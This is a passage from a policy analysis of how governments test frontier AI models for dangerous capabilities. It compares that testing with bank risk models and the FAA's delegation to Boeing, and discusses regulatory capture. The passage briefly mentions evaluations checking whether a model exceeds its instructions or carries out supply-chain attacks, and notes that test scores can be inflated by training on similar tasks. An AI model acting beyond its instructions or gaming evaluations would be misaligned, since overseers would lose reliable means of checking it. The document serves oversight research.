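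The objection is that a government test then has no definite effect. UK AISI could have found supply-chain attacks in 12% of runs or in 60%, and OpenAI would still have decided whether to go ahead. UK AISI can publish its findings, which may embarrass a company or inform its customers, but its post on Astra came out more than three weeks after the release. Responsibility also means less when a bad decision has few legal consequences. The EU AI Office can challenge a provider's reasoning, but neither of the institutes that have tested OpenAI's models can.

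UK AISI's reasons for refusing to call a model safe do not apply equally to calling one dangerous. A single convincing demonstration can be enough to establish that a model has reached a capability threshold, whereas establishing that it is safe would require ruling out every serious way it could cause harm, including ways nobody has thought of. Narrow tests and short deadlines make testers more likely to miss a danger, but they do not invalidate a genuine demonstration of a dangerous capability. An institute could therefore report that a model has met a developer's published threshold without commenting on models that have not, and the developer would have to explain any disagreement publicly.

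## What banking and aviation learned from using firms' own risk models

Bank supervisors and aircraft regulators relied on firms' own risk assessments long before anyone tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. Their experience is useful because people could later check those assessments against outcomes. Researchers can compare a bank's risk estimate for a loan with what happened to the loan. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, investigators could compare the company's assumptions about pilots with what the pilots did.

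### How a bank's estimate sets its own capital requirement

A bank's capital is, roughly, the funding that comes from its shareholders rather than from depositors or lenders, and it absorbs losses first. The Basel Committee, where supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common rules, sets minimum levels. Under its first accord, in 1988, banks needed as much capital for a loan to a financially sound manufacturer as for one to a struggling rival. The struggling firm paid more interest, so the rule gave banks a reason to prefer lending to it.

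Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to correct this by letting banks use their own risk estimates if supervisors approved. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the calculation. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year ($PD$). It combines this with the share of the loan it would then lose ($LGD$), which the most sophisticated banks also estimate for themselves. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the loan, the capital required per euro lent is

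$$K = LGD \times \left[ N\!\left(\frac{G(PD) + \sqrt{R}\;G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right) - PD \right]$$

Here $N$ is the normal distribution function, $G$ is its inverse, and $R$ measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together. The term with $N$ converts the default rate in an ordinary year into the rate in an extremely bad one. For a company with a $PD$ of 1%, the converted rate is about 14%. The formula then subtracts the losses of an ordinary year, which the bank should cover from income and provisions.

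Regulators chose the figure 0.999, which means that a bank's capital should be enough in all but one year in a thousand. Basel II therefore had a public risk threshold of the kind Koessler and colleagues want regulators to define for AI, but each bank measured how close it was to that threshold.

A risk weight scales the basic capital requirement of 8%, so a weight of 50% means capital worth 4% of the loan. The table below applies weights from the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) to an unsecured loan of €1 million for two and a half years, on which the bank would lose 45% if the borrower defaulted.

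| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 92.32% | €73,900 |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | €55,700 |
| 0.25% | 49.47% | €39,600 |
| None (standard approach) | 100% | €80,000 |

A bank that lowers its estimate of a borrower's default risk from 1% to 0.5% needs about €18,200 less capital, even though the borrower is no safer. The bank can use the difference to support more lending.

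A bank can hide the saving most easily among its safest borrowers. Cutting an estimated default rate from 0.10% to 0.05% saves €8,000 on the same loan, slightly more than cutting it from 6% to 5%. Suppose a supervisor checks 1,000 borrowers whose true default rate is 0.10%. If their defaults are independent, none will default in about 37% of years, so a year without defaults is weak evidence about whether the bank's 0.05% estimate was too low.

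Supervisors set conditions on banks' use of their own models. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for managing risk. After approval, the bank had to validate the model annually and adjust it if its estimates did not match actual defaults.

### German estimates before and after they affected capital

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 45 German banks that adopted the new approach, using data from 2008 to 2012. Supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time over several years, so two banks could lend to the same company in the same year when only one bank's estimate affected its capital. The other bank also had to report an estimate, but its portfolio was still waiting for approval. Comparing estimates for the same company avoided the distortion caused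 by some banks lending to riskier companies than others.

Both banks were estimating the same probability of default, because loan contracts usually contain a clause under which a company that defaults on one loan defaults on all of them. Yet the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, with a reported probability of 0.38%, correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

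Averages for all the loans these banks made show the same problem from another side.

| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not yet affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The interest rates are the most awkward evidence for the banks. They charged more for the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk when they set the price. (Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so only for a small part of the sample.)

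If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed roughly €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. About €24.4 billion of this would have been for the quarter of loans that banks rated least likely to default. Banks estimated an average default probability of 0.06% for that quarter, but 0.53% defaulted.

Random, unintentional errors could explain some of that ninefold gap, because the loans with the lowest estimates will include many that a bank accidentally rated as too safe. But such errors should also make the highest estimates too high, and defaults exceeded those estimates too, by a factor of about 1.2. The comparison of two banks lending to the same company doesn't have this problem.

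Banks do not seem to have gone back and lowered their old estimates, since the estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new system. But estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's managers. A supervisor who checked that the bank was still using the approved model would not have detected such an omission.

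Banks may also have underestimated risk without intending to. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk can offer the best terms and is likely to win. The loans a bank makes will therefore tend to be ones whose risk it underestimated, even if its model is unbiased on average. This "winner's curse" could have grown once lower risk estimates also reduced capital requirements. It fits the worse results for new loans, but it does not explain why banks charged higher interest on loans they reported as safer.

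Regulatory capture could explain why the supervisors failed to notice the underreporting, but so could the difficulty of their job. Large banks gained most from the reform, and those that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest. But among the adopters, the larger banks underreported less, which would be surprising if the most powerful firms had captured their supervisors. The supervisors also had to check hundreds of models, usually one at a time, and did not see the interest rates. An honest but overloaded supervisor could easily have missed a bias that researchers found only by pooling five years of data from 45 banks.

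### Different banks' estimates for the same loan

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used regulators' records of such loans to compare what different banks reported about the same borrower in the same quarter. The data covered 15 banks and 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013.

One bank's risk estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital relative to their risk-weighted loans tended to report lower probabilities of default. For a whole portfolio, the gap in reported probabilities between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%.

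Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time and found that its estimates tended to fall relative to other banks' when its capital ratio fell. They made this comparison because a bank with little capital might just be more optimistic, since a management that tolerates risk could choose both low capital and low estimates. Differences were also larger for private companies, where less public information is available to contradict a bank. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the interest they charged, so these banks apparently knew things about their borrowers that they left out of their estimates.

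The American study cannot show which bank's estimates were right, because it compares them with one another and not with actual defaults. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine how much capital they had to hold, though they may already have been choosing methods that would suit them once the estimates did.

The two studies seem to disagree about where the bias is greatest. Behn and colleagues found the most bias among the safest borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found that capital-poor banks reduced their estimates most for riskier ones. Much of the difference may come from the units, since the German study mainly measured proportional differences and the American one measured percentage points. In the earlier example, a bank could save about the same amount by halving an estimate of 0.10% or by taking a sixth off an estimate of 6%.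 Halving the smaller estimate is the larger proportional cut, but it lowers the estimate by only 0.05 percentage points, compared with one percentage point for the other.

### Comparing banks and limiting what their models can save

One response was to make banks' estimates easier to compare. In 2009, American regulators expanded their programme for shared loans, requiring banks adopting Basel II to report their risk estimates every quarter. The Basel Committee published a large comparison in 2013, which found that estimates varied widely between banks even for the same loans, according to Behn, Haselmann and Vig's 2015 draft of *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*.

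Supervisors who compare banks' estimates can identify a bank that is out of line, but not an error that all the banks share. If every bank reports half the true risk, the median is also half the true risk. Plosser and Santos warn that under such comparisons a bank might start to report what it expects other banks to report, which would make the estimates more alike but no more accurate. They also note that supervisors had no specified penalty for a model that performed badly, and suggest that the expected punishment for misreporting should exceed the gain.

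Basel III, in the version agreed in December 2017, limits how much a bank can gain by using its own risk models. Banks may still use them, and the current chapter of the Basel Committee's rules, *IRB approach*, still makes capital depend on estimates of default. But a bank's total risk-weighted assets can no longer fall below 72.5% of what the standard calculation would give. The Committee's timetable phases in this floor until 2028, and some countries are moving more slowly.

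Suppose a bank made only loans like the one in the example. The standard calculation requires €80,000 of capital for each loan, so the floor is €58,000. An estimate of 1% still requires €73,900, which is above the floor. Lowering the estimate to 0.5% saves €15,900 instead of the €18,200 it would save without the floor, and any estimate below about 0.55% produces the same requirement. Real banks have a mixture of loans, and the floor applies to the total. A bank can therefore still reduce the capital it needs by using a low estimate in one portfolio, if the requirements for its other loans keep the total above the floor.

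The floor is expensive for a bank that really does lend to safe companies. If its borrowers have a true default probability of 0.10%, it would hold about €23,700 of capital per loan under its own model, but the floor requires almost two and a half times as much. Such a bank may make riskier loans that earn more for the same capital, which is the problem Basel II set out to solve. The rules allow some of that distortion because supervisors cannot reliably tell a bank with safe borrowers from one whose model understates its risk.

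Behn and colleagues expect that having supervisors rather than banks build the models would reduce the bias, but doubt that it would remove it. Once banks know which facts a model uses, they can choose borrowers who score as safe but are risky in ways the model does not measure. Behn and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

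### Boeing's assumption about pilots

Delegation goes further in aviation, where a manufacturer's employees can do part of the regulator's own work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before an American airline can fly it. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer appoint a unit of its own staff to check designs on the agency's behalf and make some of the decisions about whether they comply with regulations. The manufacturer pays these employees even though they represent the FAA. Boeing has had such a unit since 2009.

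The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could make the nose rise too easily in certain manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly when this wasn't needed.

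The safety of the design then depended on how dangerous such a failure would be. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. For a "major" failure, which makes the crew's job harder but leaves the aircraft under control, the limit is about once in 100,000 hours. As with Basel II, a public body set the limits, but the firm's own assessment determined which one applied.

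Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major hazard. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and treat it like a familiar fault in which the tail's motor runs by itself. In September 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, reported that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the tail move, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would set off the software. In a real failure, pilots would also face a shaking control column and conflicting warnings about speed and altitude.

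FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond in about four seconds, but Boeing had evidence that this could be wrong. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, according to the final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in September 2020. Some of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the session, but no one told the agency.

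The FAA was also poorly placed to question Boeing because knowledge of the software was uneven among its staff. Boeing originally intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but important certification engineers did not. In 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. As a result, many pilots did not know the system existed, even though they were expected to counteract it.

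A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS, and the crews could not regain control.

Boeing had commercial reasons to prefer a lenient assessment. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Treating MCAS as a significant new system would have put the promise at risk. Boeing was later charged with conspiring to defraud the FAA group that decided on pilot training. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve the criminal charge, including compensation to airlines and families.

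### Why the FAA still delegates

After the crashes, Congress tightened delegation rather than ending it. The practical case for keeping it was strong. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Even with the money, it would have had to hire many of those engineers from the companies they would check.

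Delegation also had a good record. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades while flying became much safer. Between February 2009 and the start of 2025, no large American airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger. This does not prove that delegation made flying safer, since better engines, training and accident investigation also contributed. But flying would probably not have become so safe if manufacturers' employees always approved whatever their firms wanted.

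The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 focuses on failures in the 737 MAX certification. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them. The FAA must review and validate assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates a finding on a critical design feature. It also approves each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, assigns them FAA advisers, and can penalise managers who interfere with their work.

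These changes improve the employees' position without changing who pays them. An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities to retaliate against staff who acted for the FAA, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs.

### How far the comparison with AI testing holds

Like the banks and Boeing, AI developers have information that outsiders lack, and they save money when a risk estimate is lenient. A developer that places its model below a capability threshold can release it sooner and with cheaper safeguards. The German evidence suggests that this incentive can bias results even when a regulator has approved the method in advance, because the firm still chooses many of the inputs. In an AI test, the equivalent choices include how much effort to put into elicitation and whether to count a borderline answer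 as a success.

AI developers have a different incentive, however. A bank saves a little capital with each small reduction in a risk estimate, so it can gain by understating thousands of them slightly. A developer gains a great deal by understating the ability of a model just above a capability threshold, but nothing if the model is far below it. Any bias should therefore be concentrated in close decisions, such as Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2. Nothing published shows that Anthropic was lenient in that case, and OpenAI took the stricter reading for Astra. A few decisions by a few companies are not enough to reveal the kind of pattern that Behn and colleagues found in more than 200,000 observations.

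AI risk estimates are also harder to check than banks' estimates because there are so few past losses. Bank supervisors eventually learn how many borrowers defaulted, but nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI models. The absence of such catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. If 50 models had each been in use for a year without a catastrophe, the annual chance of one per model could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

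A rule like the Basel floor, under which a developer's estimate could not fall below 72.5% of the standard figure, would be difficult to adopt for AI because there is no standard calculation. UK AISI's simulated network attack is a common test for different models, but there is no agreed way to convert its result into expected harm or a required level of protection. There is no common test for biology. Bank regulators had agreed on a crude standard approach to capital almost 20 years before they let banks depart from it, whereas governments encountered AI companies' own methods with no standard in place.

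Comparing several estimates of the same thing is more feasible, since a government institute and an outside firm can both test the same model. But the fifteen banks that Plosser and Santos compared were all estimating the same probability, while OpenAI and UK AISI used different tests to study whether Astra would exceed its instructions. Their disagreement therefore does not show that either was biased.

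Aviation is a closer parallel to the way testers depend on developers' knowledge, although the legal position is almost the reverse. The FAA delegates some of its authority to a manufacturer and can take it back. It also grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. UK AISI and CAISI have no such authority to delegate and cannot keep a model off the market.

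## When using a developer's test is reasonable and when it is capture

Researchers could judge banks' and Boeing's assessments after borrowers defaulted and aircraft crashed. AI testers have to decide whether to trust a developer's test before any comparable failure occurs. They can look at how the test reached the government and what officials could do if it proved wrong.

### The case for relying on developers

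In September 2024 California's governor asked three experts to lead a study of how the state should govern advanced AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which governments build on the industry's expertise and also set up strong independent checks on companies' safety claims. It supports this with case studies from consumer products and energy.

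A developer's engineers have watched the model succeed and fail thousands of times, and their knowledge of which tools and instructions help it perform best is hard to replace. A government team that ignored this knowledge on principle would probably build a worse test. Badly built tests usually make a model look weaker than it is, so this kind of independence would make the public less safe.

Sharing a threshold also makes results comparable. Anterola and colleagues want all companies to have a common minimum and measurement procedure so that auditors can compare them. But they want this because the companies chose their present thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. Comparability is a reason for everyone to use the same threshold, regardless of who writes it.

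Excluding developers would still leave officials exposed to other private interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because many groups besides AI companies have money at stake. Lawyers, universities, and health care and media companies could lose business to AI and press a regulator to hold it back. This concern applies more to general regulation than to a test for biological weapons, where few people in these industries will have a view on the pass mark.

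### American law on borrowed standards

An American official accused of copying industry could reply that Congress asked for something similar. The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires federal agencies to use technical standards that "voluntary consensus standards bodies" have developed or adopted. An agency may decline if using them would be unlawful or impractical, but its head must send an explanation to the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

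Whether the reply works depends on what "consensus" means. OMB's guidance on the Act, Circular A-119 (2016), lists five attributes that a standards body's process must have. The table's right-hand column applies them to a safety framework that one company writes for itself.

| Attribute | What the process must offer | One company's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part without discrimination, and the procedures are transparent | The company chooses whom to consult |
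| Balance | Many kinds of participant have a meaningful role, and no single interest dominates | One interest writes the text |
| Due process | Participants get notice, time to review drafts and a fair way to resolve conflicting views | The company decides which objections to consider |
| Appeals | An impartial process handles procedural complaints | Outsiders have nowhere to appeal |
| Consensus | Participants reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity | The company's leadership approves the text |

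A company can take advice widely and still fail on balance, appeals and consensus. The legal preference therefore doesn't cover company frameworks.

A standard from an association of AI developers would come closer, but its balance could still be challenged. Competition Policy International (2019) describes a dispute over AMTSO, an organisation that sets standards for testing anti-malware software and whose principal members included Symantec, a maker of such software. NSS, a company that tested these products, brought a competition claim, and AMTSO and Symantec sought the legal protection given to standards organisations. In June 2019 the Justice Department urged the court not to dismiss the claim at that stage, because whether AMTSO qualified as a standards organisation was a question of fact. The department pointed to the same attributes, including openness and balance.

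OMB still allows an agency to use another suitable standard or write its own when no suitable consensus standard exists, which is roughly the case for dangerous AI capabilities. An agency could therefore adopt OpenAI's threshold, but it could not claim that the law required it to. OMB also expects agencies to weigh how much a standard protects the public, whether small companies can comply, and what it would cost the agency to develop an alternative.

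OMB says that a standard that specifies a method of testing and is "primarily empirical" ordinarily needs less scrutiny than one with less objective elements. By that reasoning, officials can borrow a practice network after a fairly light check, but should examine a borrowed definition of "significant" help much more closely. This rule is sensible, although the difficulty of a borrowed network is still its developer's choice.

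### The case that borrowing leads to capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. By this definition, it is not capture when companies persuade officials to do something useful, or when officials make a bad decision without the industry's involvement. The paper calls some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable" because it gives regulators expertise and a better understanding of the technology.

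In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, which includes promoting default standards and choosing how to measure safety, as an important way for the industry to influence policy. Wei and colleagues give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of a practice that experts feared would set the agenda for regulation, but add that such agenda-setting is not always harmful. Nine interviews covered information management, such as withholding details about a model or publicising only favourable examples.

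An official who learns to test from a developer also learns the developer's view of which questions a test should answer. The official can then check carefully whether a model has reached a threshold without ever asking whether the threshold was set in the right place. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies about technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The military knows more statistics and can always produce new ones, so a critic loses even when right about the policy.

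Cybercrime shows how relying on a developer's test can narrow what officials notice. Anterola and colleagues estimate that most of the extra harm from AI in this area would come from phishing, fraud and other attacks that need little skill. A government could run a developer's simulated network attack correctly for years and learn almost nothing about these low-skill attacks. UK AISI's own simulated network has the same gap, so writing a test independently does not guarantee broader coverage.

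Established companies may also gain from a test built around their own practices. The former staffer thought large firms might want the law to require what they already do, since this would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. An economist among the interviewees disagreed, because a competitor that can pay for a billion-dollar training run can also pay for tests. The economist's point is convincing for the largest models, but less so for smaller and open-source developers. Stan reports that the White House largely left these developers out when it previewed its review framework.

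Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, go much further than Wei and colleagues and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They also cite the EU Code of Practice, which industry helped draft and which, by their account, grew weaker at each stage until human rights protections became optional. The count depends on what journalists chose to cover, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The Code's history fits their argument, but companies' involvement in the drafting does not prove that they weakened the Code.

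People who agree that capture is a danger disagree about the remedy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek expertise from dominant technology companies, which are "not disinterested", and concludes that hasty legislation may expose the public to capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also gives capture as one reason to avoid a central regulator. Birhane and colleagues, by contrast, want stronger public oversight that companies cannot influence.

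Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. This is limited reassurance, since no jurisdiction they discussed was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, which left companies little to capture. The 15 mentions of agenda-setting should also be read with caution. Wei and colleagues showed the experts a table of mechanisms before asking which mattered most, which may have prompted some answers, and an expert's concern about a mechanism doesn't measure its effect.

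### Why matching tests prove neither side right

If a government's threshold for hacking matches OpenAI's word for word, officials may have examined the threshold and found it sound, or they may have adopted it without thinking to question it. At most, the match shows that OpenAI influenced the government, not whether the outcome was bad.

What officials do with a poor threshold is much more informative. A competent tester accepts good thresholds and objects to lenient ones, whereas a captured tester accepts both. Imagine that 30% of companies' thresholds are too lenient and that a competent tester would object to 70% of those. The tester would then object to 21% of all thresholds, and the chance of seeing no objection among $n$ of them is

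$$(1 - 0.3 \times 0.7)^n = 0.79^n$$

The chance of no objections is 49% for three thresholds, so a short record without objections is weak evidence of capture. For ten thresholds, the chance falls to about 9%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have together published more than ten, so a tester who had examined them all and objected to none would deserve some suspicion.

Outsiders can judge capture by whether a tester objects to a developer's test only if they would hear about the objection. UK AISI gives developers feedback in private, so it could have persuaded one to tighten a threshold without outsiders knowing. An objection can also be a formality, and it counts for little unless it leads to something like a stricter threshold, a delayed release or a public explanation of why the developer rejected it.

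There is no clear public example of a government tester rejecting, tightening or replacing a developer's threshold. The US government came closest when it suspended access to Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026, but it published no threshold to fill the gap in the company's policy. UK AISI reported less reassuring findings on Astra than OpenAI did, but without challenging OpenAI's cyber threshold.

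### Five conditions for using a developer's test

Until the public record is longer, it is more useful to ask whether a tester could notice and correct a bad threshold. Five conditions would make this likely. Each has drawbacks, and reasonable people could object to any of them.

A tester should be able to derive a threshold without starting from the developer's answer. For example, on the illustrative figures that Anterola and colleagues use, a government that will accept $1 billion a year of extra harm from ransomware can allow a success rate of 5% on the network test. If a developer proposes 50%, the government can see that this would allow $10 billion a year of extra harm. If the government's own calculation also gives about 50%, it can reasonably adopt the developer's threshold.

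The government would need analysts and crime data to do this, and many of the best analysts work for developers. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies sometimes help fund technical posts in government. The former staffer thought more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. This may be because experts recognise unworkable rules or because they share the industry's assumptions, and it would be hard to tell which.

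The condition is hard to meet in biology, where Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to calculate a threshold. Applying it strictly would leave governments with no biological threshold. It would be better for them to use a developer's threshold, say openly that it is provisional, and add the margin of safety that Raman and colleagues recommend when estimates are uncertain.

A tester should also keep some tests that developers have not seen. Comparing scores on known and unseen tasks of equal difficulty can show whether a model did well only because it had trained on similar tasks. If a model solves 80% of the known tasks and 60% of the unseen ones, 50 tasks of each kind are enough to distinguish the gap from chance, but 20 are not. A developer that runs the model on its own computers may be able to read the unseen tasks, so the tester has to keep writing new ones.

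Outsiders cannot find mistakes in tests they have not seen. A faulty task that no model could solve would make every model look safe. Testers can reduce this risk by showing tasks to independent reviewers and publishing old tasks once they have replaced them.

There should be a minimum that a company cannot lower by revising its own policy, as there now is for banks that calculate their own capital requirements. Without one, Anthropic could drop its cyber category and still comply fully with its policy. Anterola and colleagues' common minimum would leave companies free to be stricter. Some companies have given reasons to want a common minimum. As Anterola and colleagues note, Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind has written that its framework will protect society only if others provide similar protection.

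A fixed minimum can become outdated, though, and a company may treat it as all it has to do. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to plan to update thresholds and, if necessary, replace the metrics they are based on. This addresses the problem of outdated thresholds if the government makes the changes and explains them, but it does less about companies that aim only for the minimum.

The people who set the standard should be separate from those who apply it, because someone who has written a threshold will be slow to conclude that it was a mistake. Outsiders should also have a say, because they can notice missing dangers. The first draft of Raman and colleagues' recommendations, in November 2024, covered dangerous abilities that malicious users could exploit. After a workshop that December with people from universities, companies, civil society and government, and further comments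 by email, they added broader harms such as large-scale discrimination.

That revision took about three months, longer than the 60 days American agencies had to create their classified benchmark. Consultation also gives companies another chance to lobby. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. An open invitation to comment could therefore draw very one-sided comments, which is why OMB requires balance as well as openness.

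Finally, the tester should publish where each part of the test came from. For the hospital test, it could state in a few lines that a police agency described the attack, officials set the threshold, a developer built the network, and a university wrote the scoring program. Readers would then know which part to examine for bias. This is the easiest of the five conditions to meet. A government might worry that naming a supplier would help developers guess the contents of a secret test, but it could usually name the type of organisation instead. If a threshold copies a company's published definition, there is little to keep secret.

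### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists has made the most developed proposal for separating these roles in the United States. Under its proposal, the Defense Department would choose assessors from the Federally Funded Research and Development Centers, research organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. The Federation names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

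These centres would check the standards for evaluating models, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this with FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Adding an assessor between developers and agencies would take time and resources, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, technical staff and secure buildings.

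The proposal deals well with dependence on developers. For example, an assessor could check, without asking a company, whether the NSA's benchmark gives models too little computing time. The centres would not delay any release if they examined the benchmark in advance, but having to examine each model would use up some of the 30 days that the government has with it.

The centres would be less independent of the agencies. The federation counts their existing relationships with those agencies as an advantage, and these would help the centres start quickly. But a centre that works regularly for the NSA may hesitate to tell the agency's director that the threshold is in the wrong place. Outsiders would also gain nothing from the assessments if the conclusions remained classified. A short public statement on whether the centres agreed with the standard would help, and would reveal very little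 about the tests.

The federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive powerful models early. These criteria, based on what an organisation does, would make it harder for officials to favour friendly companies, but would not affect how the government decides that a model is dangerous.

### Calls to publish the American framework

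A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the White House in September 2026 to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) points out that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She expects participating companies to learn their own models' scores and the public to learn nothing. By contrast, drug approval and vehicle safety involve published criteria and records that courts or independent experts can eventually review.

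De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review models before release and keep some technical details classified. She wants it to publish which capabilities lead to a review, what standard of evidence applies, and how the NSA's director decides. She also wants it to report each year how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took, and what it decided. A developer that disagreed with a decision would get a written explanation and could appeal to another government authority. This would provide some of the due process and appeals that OMB expects of a standards body.

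Publishing the framework might not reveal the threshold, because the order treats the voluntary procedure and the classified benchmark separately. A reader of the full procedure might still not know whether the NSA had used OpenAI's definition of High, though the agencies could disclose this in one sentence.

### How the government testers compare

The table applies the five conditions to the government testers. CAISI and the NSA have separate columns because they work under different arrangements.

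| Condition | UK AISI | CAISI | NSA review | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can derive a threshold independently | Unmet: Britain has not defined acceptable harm | Unknown: it reportedly had to stop publishing assessments | Unknown: the threshold is secret | Unknown: it can have models tested, but has few staff |
| Keeps tests that developers have not seen | Met: 32 private hacking tasks in 2024, and a new test for Astra | Unknown: NIST announced exclusive data, but its suppliers are unclear | Unknown: nobody has disclosed who wrote the tasks | Unknown: the Code covers providers' tests, not the Office's |
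| Has a minimum that companies cannot lower | Unmet: it has no statutory powers | Unmet: its agreements are voluntary | Unmet: companies can decline the review | Met for the list of dangers; unmet for the level of ability |
| Separates setting from applying, and hears outsiders | Unmet: developers set and apply the thresholds | Unmet: developers set and apply the thresholds | Unmet: the NSA's director does both | Unmet: providers do both, though the Office can object |
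| Publishes the origin of each part | Met for most hacking tasks in 2024; unmet for biology | Unmet: its current assessments are not public | Unmet: even the framework is unpublished | Unknown: the Code's reporting duties apply to providers |

Some of these entries are debatable. UK AISI's trials with human participants help it learn what level of ability should cause concern, but it has no limit on harm to compare the results with, and setting one is a job for ministers and Parliament. CAISI has some record of working openly. Its predecessor named the makers of its tasks in 2024, and CAISI published DualChem with Scale AI in 2026. But De Mooy and Hickok cite reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments.

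The NSA's entry for a minimum is the hardest to judge. No company can change the agencies' threshold by editing its own policy, so in that respect the American review is stronger than the British one. But companies can stay out of the review, and reaching the threshold only makes a model subject to a request for early access. If refusing has become too risky for large developers, as some lawyers suggest, the review works more like a real minimum for them than the order's wording implies.

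The EU AI Office has only a partial minimum standard, because the Code specifies four risks but lets each provider decide what level of capability defines a risk tier. A company that raises a tier may face an objection from the Office, but the Code sets no fixed limit on how high the tier can go.

How much an unmet condition matters depends on what the tester has borrowed. For a borrowed practice network, unseen tasks and a published origin provide most of the protection, and UK AISI does fairly well on both outside biology. A borrowed threshold also needs an independent calculation, a minimum, and someone other than its author to apply it. UK AISI does badly on these three conditions, but it neither sets thresholds nor decides on releases, so the weakness affects what happens after its tests more than the tests themselves. The NSA sets and applies a threshold, but outsiders cannot tell whether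 it calculated or copied it.
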